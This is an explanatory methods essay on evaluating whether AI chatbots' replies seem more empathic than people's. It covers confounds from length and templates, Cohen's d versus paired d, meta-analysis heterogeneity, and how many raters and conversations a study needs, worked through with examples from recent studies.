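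A study with ten questions can easily miss a real difference. The review estimates that GPT-4's replies led the clinicians' by 0.83 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 1.75), so the true difference could be zero or very large.

Comparing the two p-values is also a mistake. Suppose full replies lead by 0.9 points with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.25, and brief replies lead by 0.5 with a standard error of 0.32. The first lead is significant and the second is not, with a p-value of about .12. But the leads differ by only 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.41 if the two estimates are independent, which is little evidence that shortening the replies mattered. Researchers have to compare full and brief replies directly. To show that brief replies are no different from the clinicians', they would need to decide beforehand what gap is too small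 to matter, perhaps 0.3 points, and then find that the confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within 0.3 points of zero.

There is also some doubt about the result itself. An earlier conference abstract by Soroudi gives the brief replies an average of 2.875 and a p-value below .001. It gives the same average for all the chatbot replies together, which would mean that length made no difference. One of the figures may be a copying error, but either way the study can't establish how much length matters.

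The breast reconstruction study's readability results are more informative. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the clinicians' replies averaged 53.3 and the chatbots' 36.0, so easier reading can't explain the chatbots' lead. But Flesch scores depend only on word and sentence length, so good grammar and organization could still have impressed the raters. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026) also found that chatbot replies were longer and harder to read than physicians' replies, and that they contained more emotions and more varied ones.

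The review cites this study and the 2023 ChatGPT study as evidence that limiting the length of a chatbot's replies makes them seem less empathic, although the 2023 researchers never shortened ChatGPT's replies. Other results suggest that chatbots can keep their lead over physicians without writing longer replies. In research on cancer questions covered by the review, three chatbots were prompted to keep to the physicians' average length, and all three still scored higher for empathy. *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer* (2026), a summary from the Center to Advance Palliative Care (CAPC), describes a comparison with standardized length in which 72.4% of people with cancer preferred the AI's statements to those of palliative care physicians. They may have preferred the AI's statements because the language was more positive.

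### Ten tactics and a common template

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examines what the replies contain. It divides supportive writing into ten tactics, shown here with invented examples for the message about the dog.

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry." |
| Empowerment | "You gave him a good life, and you'll get through this." |
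| Validation | "Anyone would miss him." |
| Information | "Some employers give leave when a pet dies." |
| Paraphrasing | "You feel you should be over it by now." |
| Reappraisal | "It hurts this much because those years were good." |
| Self-disclosure | "I lost my cat last spring." |
| Advice | "Tell your manager today." |
| Assistance | "I can help you write the message." |
| Questioning | "What was he like?" |

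In the first of two studies, 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to 101 Reddit posts, and three language models answered the same posts. Then 500 online participants each rated four to eight replies from 1 to 5 for empathy and appropriateness, without knowing who had written them.

| Writer | Average empathy | Average words | Average number of tactics | Replies matching the template |
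|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.71 | 234 | 12.2 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.18 | 234 | 15.9 | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.14 | 147 | 10.5 | 85.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.20 | 166 | 10.9 | 90.1% |

The models' leads were worth 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations. Appropriateness scores followed the same pattern, possibly because of a halo effect.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote as many words as the people did on average, and the other two models wrote far fewer, so a simple preference for longer replies can't explain these results. But length could still explain some of the gap, because the human replies varied more in length than the models' did. Suppose raters give 3.2 to any reply of 100 words, 4.0 to any reply of 234 and 4.2 to any reply of 368. A person who writes one reply of 100 words and one of 368 averages 234 words and a score of 3.7, while a model that writes 234 words both times scores 4.0.

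The number of tactics doesn't explain the scores either, since Llama and Qwen used fewer than the people did. All three models did use more tactics per 100 words, roughly 7 compared with about 5 for the people. The instructions also differed, since the people had to write as a close friend of the poster, with no set length, while the models had to write as a peer supporter.

To find the template, Gueorguieva and colleagues gave each tactic a letter and searched the resulting strings for common patterns. A typical model reply may open with an emotional expression. It then paraphrases and validates, sometimes several times, and may add an emotional expression or some empowerment before moving on to advice, information and more paraphrasing. Longer versions of the template alternate between comfort and practical help. In the first study, when a model's reply matched the template, the template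 covered 85% to 92% of the reply's tactics on average.

The researchers developed the template on these replies, so they tested it on replies to 1,000 other posts, using a language model to label the tactics. The template matched 68.9% of replies from GPT-4o, 82.9% from Llama 3.3 and 59.9% from Qwen3. For human replies, they used each post's most popular comment of at least 100 words, and only 6.4% matched. This is probably partly because 68.2% of those comments included self-disclosure, which the template doesn't include. None of the three models in the first study used self-disclosure.

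A reply can match the template without being generic, because the template describes only the order of the tactics, not how closely they relate to the person's message. Reply B paraphrases, validates and then advises, so it fits the template entirely. Reply A also fits, except for its closing offer to talk, but it could be sent to almost anyone who is grieving.

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models do well because people like the template. This is plausible but unproven, because they didn't vary the template while keeping everything else the same. Comparing human replies that match the template with those that don't would be a reasonable start. They also point out that readers may not notice the pattern until they have seen it several times. A template that seems caring to a rater who reads one reply from each of several chatbots might seem mechanical to someone who has talked to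 the same chatbot every night for a month.

### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct remedy is to match the lengths of the replies before anyone rates them. Researchers can count the words and edit or replace any reply that falls outside a set range, such as within 10% of the other reply's length. They shouldn't rely on a word limit in the prompt, because in the study of the ten tactics, GPT-4 Turbo's replies averaged 234 words despite a limit of 150.

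Cutting a reply usually removes some of its content along with the words. Researchers can deal with this by also lengthening the other reply without adding anything new. Here is Reply A cut to the length of Reply B:

"I'm so sorry for your loss. Losing someone you love is one of the hardest things to go through, and whatever you're feeling is valid. I hope you can be gentle with yourself. I'm here whenever you want to talk."

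To bring Reply B up to 68 words, the researchers could insert this after its first sentence: "Eleven years is a long time to come home to the same dog, and three days is not a very long time to spend missing him afterward." It says almost nothing that the reply hasn't already said. Different raters then score each version, perhaps with these results:

| Reply | 41 words | 68 words |
|---|---|---|
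| A | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.9 |

A leads B by 0.5 points in their original forms, but by only 0.1 when both are the same length, whether long or short. Padding B also raised its score from 3.5 to 3.9, which suggests that raters were rewarding length itself. If the padded B had stayed at 3.5, the better explanation would be that the sentences cut from A had improved it.

The same method can test other features, such as whether raters value personal detail. Researchers could replace "You came home to the same dog for eleven years" with "You lost someone who was part of every single day", which also has ten words, and leave the rest of Reply B unchanged. Any single edit may be awkward, so researchers should make the same kind of change to many replies before drawing a conclusion.

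Researchers can check whether raters are paying attention to emotional fit by including a fluent reply with the wrong tone, such as "Eleven years is a good run for a dog, and many owners find that a new puppy soon fills the gap. Your manager will expect you back by now, so it is best to put this behind you and return tomorrow." This reply is as long as Reply B, has no mistakes and refers to details of the message. Raters who score it about the same as Reply B for emotional appropriateness are probably judging the writing. Researchers can also add spelling mistakes to Reply B and see how much its appropriateness score falls.

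### Balanced pairs in the Empathy Preference Benchmark

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, October 2026) mainly examines whether warmth makes models less accurate. It also builds a large set of controlled pairs and introduces the Empathy Preference Benchmark, a test for software that scores empathy.

The benchmark has about 1,000 cases, some about everyday troubles and others with a factual question inside an emotional message. For each case, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic reply and a colder one with similar practical content, and a smaller model wrote a short neutral reply. After an automatic check that the first reply was more empathetic than the second, the researchers balanced the lengths and toned down stock apologies and reassurances. People rated the replies from 1 to 5. No one saw more than one reply from the same case,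 so raters couldn't compare the versions. Three to five people rated each reply, and of two replies, the one with the higher median score counted as more empathetic.

The researchers then checked how often six automatic evaluators, two of them LLM judges, ranked the replies as people had. The evaluators agreed with people 85% to almost 100% of the time when the other reply was the short neutral one, but only 55% to 61% of the time on the balanced pairs. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 98.7% to 57.2%, so its overall figure of 78% overstates how well it judged the harder, balanced pairs.

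Tone and scoring, as well as length, could explain this drop. The neutral replies are colder as well as shorter, and the researchers counted near-ties in the balanced pairs as disagreements, which lowers the figures.

The balancing is also imperfect. In one of the paper's examples, someone who is moving has packed all their cutlery and has nothing to eat takeout with. The empathetic reply has 49 words, the colder one 68 and the neutral one 15. The empathetic reply still includes a stock phrase, telling the person not to be too hard on themselves. The colder one says that these things happen to everyone, which many people would find reassuring. Anyone who builds such pairs should publish the word counts and have a few people check the replies for problems like these.

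### Adjusting for length afterward

Researchers who can't edit the replies, perhaps because they want to study them exactly as users see them, can adjust the scores with a regression. This is a statistical model that estimates how much each feature contributes when the others stay the same. A simple version is:

score = a + b × chatbot + c × words + d × fluency

The variable "chatbot" is 1 if a chatbot wrote the reply and 0 if a person did. The coefficient b estimates how many points higher the chatbot's replies score than people's replies of the same length and fluency. Suppose the chatbot's replies score 0.6 points higher on average and are 100 words longer but equally fluent. If each extra 100 words goes with 0.4 more points among replies from the same source, b is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

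Statistical adjustment for length works only if the human and chatbot replies overlap in length. When nearly every chatbot reply is longer than every human one, the adjustment relies on extrapolating how a long human reply would have scored. The statistical model should also allow the effect of length to level off, since going from 50 words to 100 may matter more than going from 250 to 300. Different raters should score fluency and empathy, because raters who scored both would tend to give replies they found empathetic higher fluency scores (a halo effect).

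Software that measures tone isn't a safe substitute for human raters unless someone checks it first. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues tried an automatic warmth score on eight short phrases. "Just OK." scored highest, and a sympathetic reply with an apology and an offer to listen scored lowest.

Public leaderboards make a similar adjustment to preferences. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) examines why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low on Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. When the organizers controlled for length and Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, the ranking changed. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and how long a reply takes to load.

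Researchers can adjust preference rates for length by building on the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose chatbot X beats Y in 64% of comparisons, or odds of 64 to 36 (1.78). If the extra length of X's replies multiplies its odds by 1.35, its odds at equal length are 1.78 / 1.35 = 1.32, a preference rate of about 57%.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to emotional tone by adding the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. These leaderboards cover questions of all kinds, so they show that style and preference are correlated overall, but not how much style matters when someone is grieving. The evidence is also observational. Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, warns that longer answers may in fact be better, for instance because they explain their reasoning, and says it hopes to run randomized trials.

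### What adjustment takes away

In the regression example, controlling for length cut the chatbot's lead from 0.6 points to 0.2. Suppose its replies were longer because they acknowledged more of what people had written, such as the missed work and the guilt as well as the death. Length would then be a mediator, part of how the chatbot's empathy raises its ratings. Controlling for it would remove the 0.4 points that came from the extra acknowledgment, as if those sentences were padding.

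*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) deliberately removes the effect of length from an automatic benchmark for general questions. It treats length as an undesirable mediator because developers could otherwise raise their scores by making their models wordier. The adjusted scores were harder to inflate in this way and agreed better with Chatbot Arena's rankings. Adjusting for length is sensible when extra words are mostly a way to game the test, but it is harder to defend for emotional support, where some of those words may be part of what helps.

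Controlling for sentiment is riskier still. How positive or negative a reply sounds is a large part of whether it suits someone whose dog has just died, so adjusting for sentiment removes much of what a study of emotional appropriateness is meant to measure.

Researchers should therefore report both leads. The 0.6 lead is how much more empathic raters found the chatbot's replies as written, and the 0.2 lead is an estimate of what would remain if the replies were equally long. The regression can't show how much of the other 0.4 came from padding and how much from acknowledgment. To separate the two, raters would have to score edited replies, including some with words that add nothing, like the padded version of Reply B.

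## Calculating and reading effect sizes

The chatbot's lead of 0.6 points in the regression example is a raw mean difference, which is one average minus another. Every study that averages ratings should report this difference, because readers can relate it to the answers on the scale. But 0.6 points is a bigger gap on a scale from 1 to 5 than on a scale from 0 to 10, so researchers also calculate an effect size.

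Researchers report an effect size alongside a p-value because a p-value depends on the size of the sample as well as the size of the difference. Richter and colleagues and *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* both cover a study in which 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis rated answers by ChatGPT and by neurologists on the CARE questionnaire, which runs from 10 to 50. ChatGPT's answers scored 1.38 points higher, with a p-value below .01. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, but it was only 0.15 standard deviations. *Generalized Cohen's d for Multiple Means and Polytomous Settings* (2026) cites figures showing that the share of articles in leading American Psychological Association journals that report both an effect size and a p-value rose from 48% to nearly 100% over 20 years.

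### Cohen's d and Hedges' g

A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a score and the average. Cohen's d divides the raw difference by the standard deviation of the two groups combined:

d = (first mean − second mean) / pooled standard deviation

When the groups are the same size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations.

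In Ruben and colleagues' replication of the 2023 study, the chatbot's replies averaged 3.25 for empathy, with a standard deviation of 0.80, and the physicians' averaged 2.60, with a standard deviation of 0.76. The raw difference is 0.65 and the pooled standard deviation is √((0.80² + 0.76²) / 2) = 0.78, so Cohen's d is 0.65 / 0.78, or about 0.83.

In small samples, d tends to be slightly too large. Hedges' g corrects this by multiplying d by 1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1), where df, the degrees of freedom, is the total number of scores minus 2. With ten replies from each source, df is 18, the multiplier is 0.958, and a d of 0.80 becomes a g of 0.77. In the replication, the correction does not change the first two decimal places.

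### Why the paper reports 0.56

Ruben and colleagues report a d of 0.56, not 0.83, for the same comparison. They used a paired test, which takes the two replies to each question and subtracts the physician's average score from the chatbot's. The paired version of d, often written d_z, divides the average of these differences by their standard deviation. Readers can also get it from the test result:

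paired d = t / √(number of pairs)

The paper gives t(63) = 4.51. The 63 is one less than the number of pairs, so there were 64 (it seems one of the study's 65 questions is missing from the test). The paired d is 4.51 / √64, or 0.56.

The two versions differ because they divide the same 0.65 points by different standard deviations. Working backward from the paired d gives a standard deviation of about 1.15 for the 64 differences, compared with 0.78 for the scores themselves. How widely the differences vary depends on the correlation between the paired scores, which is about −0.09 here, so the physician was no more likely to score well on questions where the chatbot did than on other questions. The table shows what the paired d would be at other correlations, with the means and standard deviations of the scores unchanged.

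| Correlation between paired scores | Standard deviation of the differences | Paired d | Ordinary d |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.09 | 1.15 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.49 | 1.31 | 0.83 |

Both answers are correct. The ordinary d of 0.83 describes the gap between the two sets of replies relative to how much replies from one source vary. The paired d of 0.56 describes how consistently the chatbot's reply outscored the physician's reply to the same question. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a guide for psychologists, suggests that a version using the correlation is the best summary when the research question is about differences within the same individual. The ordinary d is safer for comparison with a study that had separate groups.

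A reader who knows the correlation can convert one into the other. *Mental fatigue is linked with attentional bias for sad stimuli*, an experiment on tiredness, uses this formula, where r is the correlation and n is the number of pairs:

d = t × √(2 × (1 − r) / n)

For the replication, this is 4.51 × √(2 × 1.09 / 64), which gives 0.83 again.

Comparing an ordinary d with a paired d can mislead. Between the original 2023 study and the replication, the raw gap fell by 57%, from 1.50 points to 0.65, and the ordinary d fell by the same proportion, from 1.91 to 0.83. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* lists the original result as 1.91, and comparing that with the replication's published paired d of 0.56 makes the drop look like about 70%. The 1.91 also assumes that the original test was unpaired. Ayers and colleagues report a t of 18.9 for 195 questions and describe the test only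 as two-tailed. If it was unpaired, d is 18.9 × √(2 / 195), or 1.91. If it was paired, the paired d is 18.9 / √195, or 1.35, and calculating the ordinary d would require the correlation.

### Partial eta squared

Studies that vary two things at once, such as the true author and the label, often report partial eta squared. It is the variation that one factor accounts for, divided by that variation plus the unexplained variation (the error). Readers can calculate it from the F statistic:

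partial eta squared = (F × df of the effect) / (F × df of the effect + df of the error)

In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, F was 89.38 for the actual author, with 1 and 59 degrees of freedom, so partial eta squared is 89.38 / (89.38 + 59), or 0.60. For the label, F was 12.08, so partial eta squared is 12.08 / (12.08 + 59), or 0.17.

The 0.60 seems to mean that authorship explained 60% of the differences between average scores, and almost certainly not 60% of the differences between people's ratings. An analysis of 1,454 individual ratings in four groups would have about 1,450 error degrees of freedom, so the 59 suggests that the researchers analyzed average scores for about 60 questions. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between individual raters, so authorship accounts for a larger share of the remaining differences.

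Partial eta squared is also hard to convert into d. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice written by either a language model or a person. The effect of the true author on ratings of cognitive empathy (how well the advice showed an understanding of the other person) had a partial eta squared of 0.32 and a d of 0.68. The usual conversion for two independent groups turns 0.32 into a d of 1.37, twice the published figure.

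### Averaging raters makes d larger

Suppose a chatbot's replies score 0.5 points higher than people's. Real differences between replies from the same source contribute 0.36 to the variance of the ratings, and disagreement between raters contributes 0.64. A single rating then has a variance of 1, and d is 0.5. If researchers average several raters' scores for each reply before they calculate d, the disagreement partly cancels out:

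| Raters averaged for each reply | Variance | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.36 + 0.64 / 3 = 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 11 | 0.36 + 0.64 / 11 = 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The replies and the 0.5-point gap are the same in all three rows, but by the usual labels, the effect grows from medium to nearly large.

Ayers and colleagues averaged three clinicians' scores for each reply, and Ruben and colleagues averaged about 11 participants' scores. Calculating d from single ratings would almost certainly have given a smaller value in either study. Averages are reasonable for a claim about the replies themselves, but a claim about what one reader would notice should be based on the spread of single ratings.

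### The probability of superiority

Most people have no feel for standard deviations, so some papers translate d into the chance that a randomly chosen reply from one source outscores a randomly chosen reply from the other:

probability of superiority = Φ(d / √2)

Φ, the normal distribution function, gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A d of 0.2 gives 56%, 0.5 gives 64% and 0.8 gives 71%. The formula assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread and that the two replies are drawn independently.

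The paired d converts to a probability with its own formula, Φ(paired d), which gives the chance that the chatbot's reply to a question outscores the physician's reply to the same question. For the replication, the ordinary d of 0.83 gives 72% and the paired d of 0.56 gives 71%. The two effect sizes therefore lead to nearly the same conclusion when each is converted with the right formula, even though they look quite different.

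This probability is easy to confuse with a preference rate. The effect size of 1.91 for the 2023 study implies a 91% chance that a random chatbot reply outscores a random physician reply for empathy, yet the clinicians preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of evaluations. These figures don't conflict, because the 91% compares empathy scores averaged over three raters, while the 78.6% is based on individual raters' judgments of which reply was better overall.

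### Treating ordered answers as numbers

All of these calculations except the preference rate treat the answers as numbers. In the 2023 study, "slightly empathetic" counted as 2, "moderately empathetic" as 3, "empathetic" as 4 and "very empathetic" as 5. Averaging assumes that each step is the same size, and nobody has shown that raters see the steps as equal.

Assuming that ratings are equally spaced can change which chatbot has the higher average. Suppose half the raters give chatbot X a 2 and the other half give it a 5, while 60% give chatbot Y a 3 and 40% give it a 4. X averages 3.5 and Y averages 3.4. If the step from 4 ("empathetic") to 5 ("very empathetic") is only half as large as the others, the 5s become 4.5s and X's average falls to 3.25, below Y's. Researchers can check for this by repeating the calculation with different spacings.

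They can also use methods that need only the order of the ratings. One is to compare every rating of X with every rating of Y and count how often X is higher, with each tie counting as half. In this example the result is 50%, whatever the spacing. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information*, which compares five chatbots' answers about hand, foot and mouth disease, reports medians instead of means. The median empathy scores ranged from 2 to 4. It also reports Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how consistently the chatbots fell in the same order. W was low, at 0.112 (p = .061), so the wide range of medians is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks. Rank methods also have a drawback, which is that they don't show how many points separate the chatbots.

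Means and rank methods usually lead to the same conclusion when most ratings fall in the middle of the scale and the gap is wide. The choice between them matters more when ratings cluster at one end or raters fall into two groups that score differently.

### "Small", "medium" and "large"

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For partial eta squared, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14. Ruben and colleagues follow both conventions. Their replication result is therefore medium at 0.56, but it would have been large if they had reported the ordinary d of 0.83. The label's effect counts as large, with a partial eta squared of 0.17, though the difference was only 0.30 points on a five-point scale.

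Labels such as "small" and "large" describe a difference relative to the spread of scores, not its practical value. Suppose a new version of a chatbot cuts the share of replies that encourage self-harm from 2% to 1%. If each reply is scored 1 when it does this and 0 when it doesn't, d is about 0.08, which is below the usual cutoff for a small effect, yet half as many people would receive such a reply. A large d can also describe a trivial difference. If nearly all replies score between 3.9 and 4.1, a gap of 0.1 points could produce a d of 1 without any user noticing.

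To judge whether a difference in ratings matters in practice, researchers need to know what one point on the scale corresponds to, such as how many more people would return for a second conversation or follow the chatbot's advice. If they don't know this, they can at least set, before the study, the smallest difference that would change their decision.

### What pooled studies show

A meta-analysis combines effect sizes from several studies into a weighted average. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* covers 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 and pools 13 of them, all of which tested ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The pooled standardized mean difference, a general name for measures like d and g, was 0.87 in the chatbot's favor (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). The formula above converts this to a 73% probability of superiority.

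The evidence behind this number is weak. The reviewers judged six of the 15 studies to be at serious risk of bias and the other nine at moderate risk. Only the multiple sclerosis study used a validated measure of empathy, and it found the smallest lead for ChatGPT in the pool, 0.15. That is a reason for caution, though one study can't show that better measurement shrinks the effect. The reviewers also had to approximate some standard deviations that the original papers left out, and d is very sensitive to the standard deviation used.

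The review describes its effect size of 0.87 standard deviations as roughly 2 points on a 10-point scale. This conversion is correct only if ratings on that scale have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. In the replication, the standard deviation was 0.78 points on a five-point scale, so the same effect size would be about 0.7 points on that scale.

The 0.87 also comes from old models, so it describes past performance. In the Japanese study of end-of-life care, GPT-5 scored only 0.12 to 0.22 points higher than the physicians.

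A bigger problem is that the results of the 13 studies vary widely. The effects ranged from −0.99, where raters found dermatologists more empathic than ChatGPT, to 2.08, where GPT-4 outscored the staff who answer patients' complaints. Researchers call such variation heterogeneity. A common measure of it, I², estimates the share of the variation between results that is beyond what chance would produce, and here it was 97%. With so much heterogeneity, the average depends heavily on which studies people happened to run. More studies of dermatology, for example, might have lowered it.

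The confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.20 is a range for the average effect, whereas a prediction interval shows where the effect in the next study is likely to fall. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* reports both for 11 trials that measured depressive symptoms, where a negative effect means fewer symptoms. The average effect was −0.46, with a confidence interval of −1.02 to 0.10 and a prediction interval of −1.50 to 0.58.

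For the nine GPT-4 studies in the empathy review, the average effect was 1.03 (0.71 to 1.35) and the variance between studies was 0.19. This gives a prediction interval of roughly −0.1 to 2.1, so a hospital planning its own comparison of GPT-4 and its staff should have expected anything from no difference to a very large one. The four GPT-3.5 studies averaged 0.51 (−0.14 to 1.16). The difference between the two sets of studies wasn't statistically significant, and they also differed in their questions, raters and professionals, so the higher average for GPT-4 may not be due to the newer model.

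Richter and colleagues pooled four studies and got an effect of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60), with an I² of 73%. Three of the four studies listed in their results are also in the larger review, so this is not independent confirmation. Without the fourth study, their average rises to about 1.25. The larger review gives the three shared studies effects of 0.15, 0.80 and 1.44, which average 0.80 unweighted. The usual weighting by precision would lower this average, so the two reviews must have calculated different effects from the same papers. Richter and colleagues say that they had to estimate some missing measures of variance, and their methods section lists a slightly different set of studies. Either could explain the difference.

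### Two effects in opposite directions

Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, look beyond medicine. They reviewed 23 studies, according to APS Observer's *Teaching* column. In the most common design, third-party raters scored replies to descriptions of someone in need of support. In a companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Ong and colleagues pooled the results. All 19 effect sizes favored AI, and the pooled Hedges' g was 0.54, which corresponds to a probability of superiority of about 65%.

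The difference between 0.54 and 0.87 may come from who wrote the human replies. Many of the professionals in the medical review were answering routine messages and had no particular reason to sound warm, whereas the people in psychology experiments often knew their task was to be supportive.

Ong and colleagues also describe the label effect, which works against AI. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, for example, an AI label lowered ratings of the advice's overall quality by 0.26 standard deviations and ratings of its emotional empathy by 0.21. The 0.54 describes the effect of the text alone. Subtracting another study's label effect from it wouldn't give the lead that informed users perceive, because that effect varies with the raters and the wording of the label.

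### The "wisdom of the crowd" critique

Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, accepts that raters have often preferred AI's replies but disputes what this shows. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026) compares the result to the "wisdom of the crowd". *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives the example of a livestock fair in 1906, where Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses about a cow's weight. The average was more accurate than most individual guesses because people's errors canceled out. Thornton argues that a language model's replies lose the quirks and mistakes of any one writer in a similar way, because the model learns from an enormous number of people's writing. On this view, the studies compare a blend of many people with one person at a time.

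The effect size d depends on which humans are in the comparison. Suppose people's replies average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and a model's replies always score 3.8. The model is one human standard deviation above the human average. But if the human scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the human replies score higher than the model's, and the best of five human replies would score 3.9 on average. The data can support the claim that AI beats the typical person who took part, but the claim that AI is better at empathy than humans goes beyond what the data show.

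If Thornton is right, the human replies should vary more in quality than the AI replies. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* provides some evidence of this, with a standard deviation for cognitive empathy of 1.12 for human advice and 0.81 for AI advice. This may be partly because the AI's scores were closer to the top of the scale and had less room to vary. In Ruben and colleagues' data, the chatbot's scores varied less than the physicians' under either label, but slightly more in the replication comparison.

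The analogy has limits. Averaging guesses about a weight cancels errors because the guesses are numbers, but it isn't clear what averaging two letters of condolence would mean. Companies also train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, which could raise the chatbots' scores even without any crowd effect. A more direct test would be to have several people write a reply together and compare it with the model's.

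Thornton's second argument is that using AI empathy, like using a placebo, may not be ethically justified even if it clearly benefits people. Effect sizes therefore cannot settle whether it should be used.

Much of what Ong says in the Association for Psychological Science's article is compatible with Thornton's critique, though Ong doesn't answer Thornton directly. Ong says that AI "has learned all the right things to say" and that many scientists see its empathy as a thin veil of human empathy. Ong puts more weight on practical advantages, such as a chatbot's patience and availability at 2 a.m., which studies of single written replies don't measure. They seem to disagree more about how impressive the ratings are than about the ratings themselves.

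### What a paper should report

Readers can check an effect size only if the paper gives them the numbers behind it.

| What to report | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Both means and standard deviations | Recalculate d and see the gap in points |
| The number of replies, and how many raters each score averages | Judge how much averaging enlarged d |
| Whether the comparison was paired, and the correlation between paired scores | Convert between the paired and ordinary d |
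| The formula, including any small-sample correction | Compare the result with other studies |
| The test statistic and its degrees of freedom | Check the sample size and partial eta squared |
| A confidence interval for the effect size | See how precise the estimate is |
| The share of raters who gave each answer | Test whether the result depends on equal steps |

A meta-analysis should also list the effect it calculated for each study, explain how it filled in missing standard deviations, and give a prediction interval.

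*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* shows why papers should report means and standard deviations alongside effect sizes. For cognitive empathy, the AI advice averaged 4.17 and the human advice 3.50, with standard deviations of 0.81 and 1.12. These give a d of 0.69, which matches the reported 0.68 within rounding. For motivational empathy, which concerns the wish to help, the means were 4.28 and 3.93 and the standard deviations 0.80 and 1.02. These give a d of about 0.38, but the paper again reports 0.68, with the same confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.82. Somebody probably copied the first result into the second sentence. A meta-analyst who used the published figure would overstate the effect by almost 80%. Readers can catch the mistake only because the paper also reports the means and standard deviations.

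## How many raters and conversations are enough

Readers can learn little from a correctly calculated effect size if it comes from a handful of raters or a dozen messages. The raters are a sample of the people who could have judged the replies, and the conversations are a sample of those the chatbot could have had. When a study compares a chatbot with people, the writers of the human replies are a third sample. The size of each sample limits how well the results generalize to other raters, conversations or writers, and enlarging one sample doesn't make up for another being too small.

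If three raters compare replies to 4,000 messages, the researchers learn precisely what those three people prefer and almost nothing about anyone else. With 4,000 raters and a single pair of replies, they learn precisely which of the two those raters prefer, but almost nothing about how replies to other messages would be judged.

The number of writers matters in the same way. HEART's 900 human replies came from 12 writers. Suppose differences in skill give writers' average scores a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The average score across 12 writers then has a standard error of at least 0.4 / √12, or about 0.12 points, even if each writes a thousand replies. With five writers, it would be at least 0.18.

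### A 60% preference rate from 40 pairs

Suppose raters compare 40 pairs of conversations, one with a new chatbot and one with an old chatbot in each pair, and prefer the new chatbot in 24 pairs, or 60%. The Wilson interval is a good 95% confidence interval for small samples like this:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of independent judgments and z is 1.96. With p = 0.6 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 45% to 74%, so the true rate could be slightly below half or close to three quarters.

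Now suppose three raters judged every pair and 72 of their 120 votes went to the new chatbot. With n = 120, the interval narrows to about 51% to 68%. It now excludes 50%, so the researchers could report a significant preference. But the formula assumes that the votes are independent. If one conversation contains an obvious blunder, all three raters will probably vote against it, and the second and third votes add little information. Researchers can correct for this by calculating an effective number of votes:

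effective number = votes / (1 + (votes per pair − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how similar votes on the same pair are. If it is 0.4, the effective number of votes is 120 / 1.8, or about 67, and the interval widens to about 48% to 71%, which includes 50% again. Adding raters could never raise the effective number above 40 / 0.4 = 100, because there would still be only 40 pairs.

This correction accounts for votes that share a pair, but not for votes that share a rater. If the three raters chose the new chatbot 30, 22 and 20 times out of 40, removing the first rater would lower the preference rate from 60% to 52.5%. A researcher who wants to generalize to other raters has only three observations, 75%, 55% and 50%, and the usual confidence interval for their average runs from 27% to 93%.

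### What recent papers did

Papers that introduce new methods for emotional support often rely on samples of about this size. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents UKA, a system that keeps several guesses about what the user needs and uses them when choosing a reply. For each of four combinations of benchmark and language model, three annotators compared 40 pairs of dialogues, without knowing which system had produced which, and chose the one in each pair that better supported the user.

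Xu and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these comparisons. All eight of their win rates match whole numbers of wins out of 40 (58% would be 23 wins, for example), so each pair probably counted once, by majority vote. The Wilson intervals in the table depend on this assumption.

| Benchmark and model | UKA against a stored-strategies method | UKA against a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
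| ESConv, Seed-1.6-36B | 58% (42% to 71%) | 80% (65% to 90%) |
| ESConv, Qwen3-235B | 48% (33% to 63%) | 75% (60% to 86%) |
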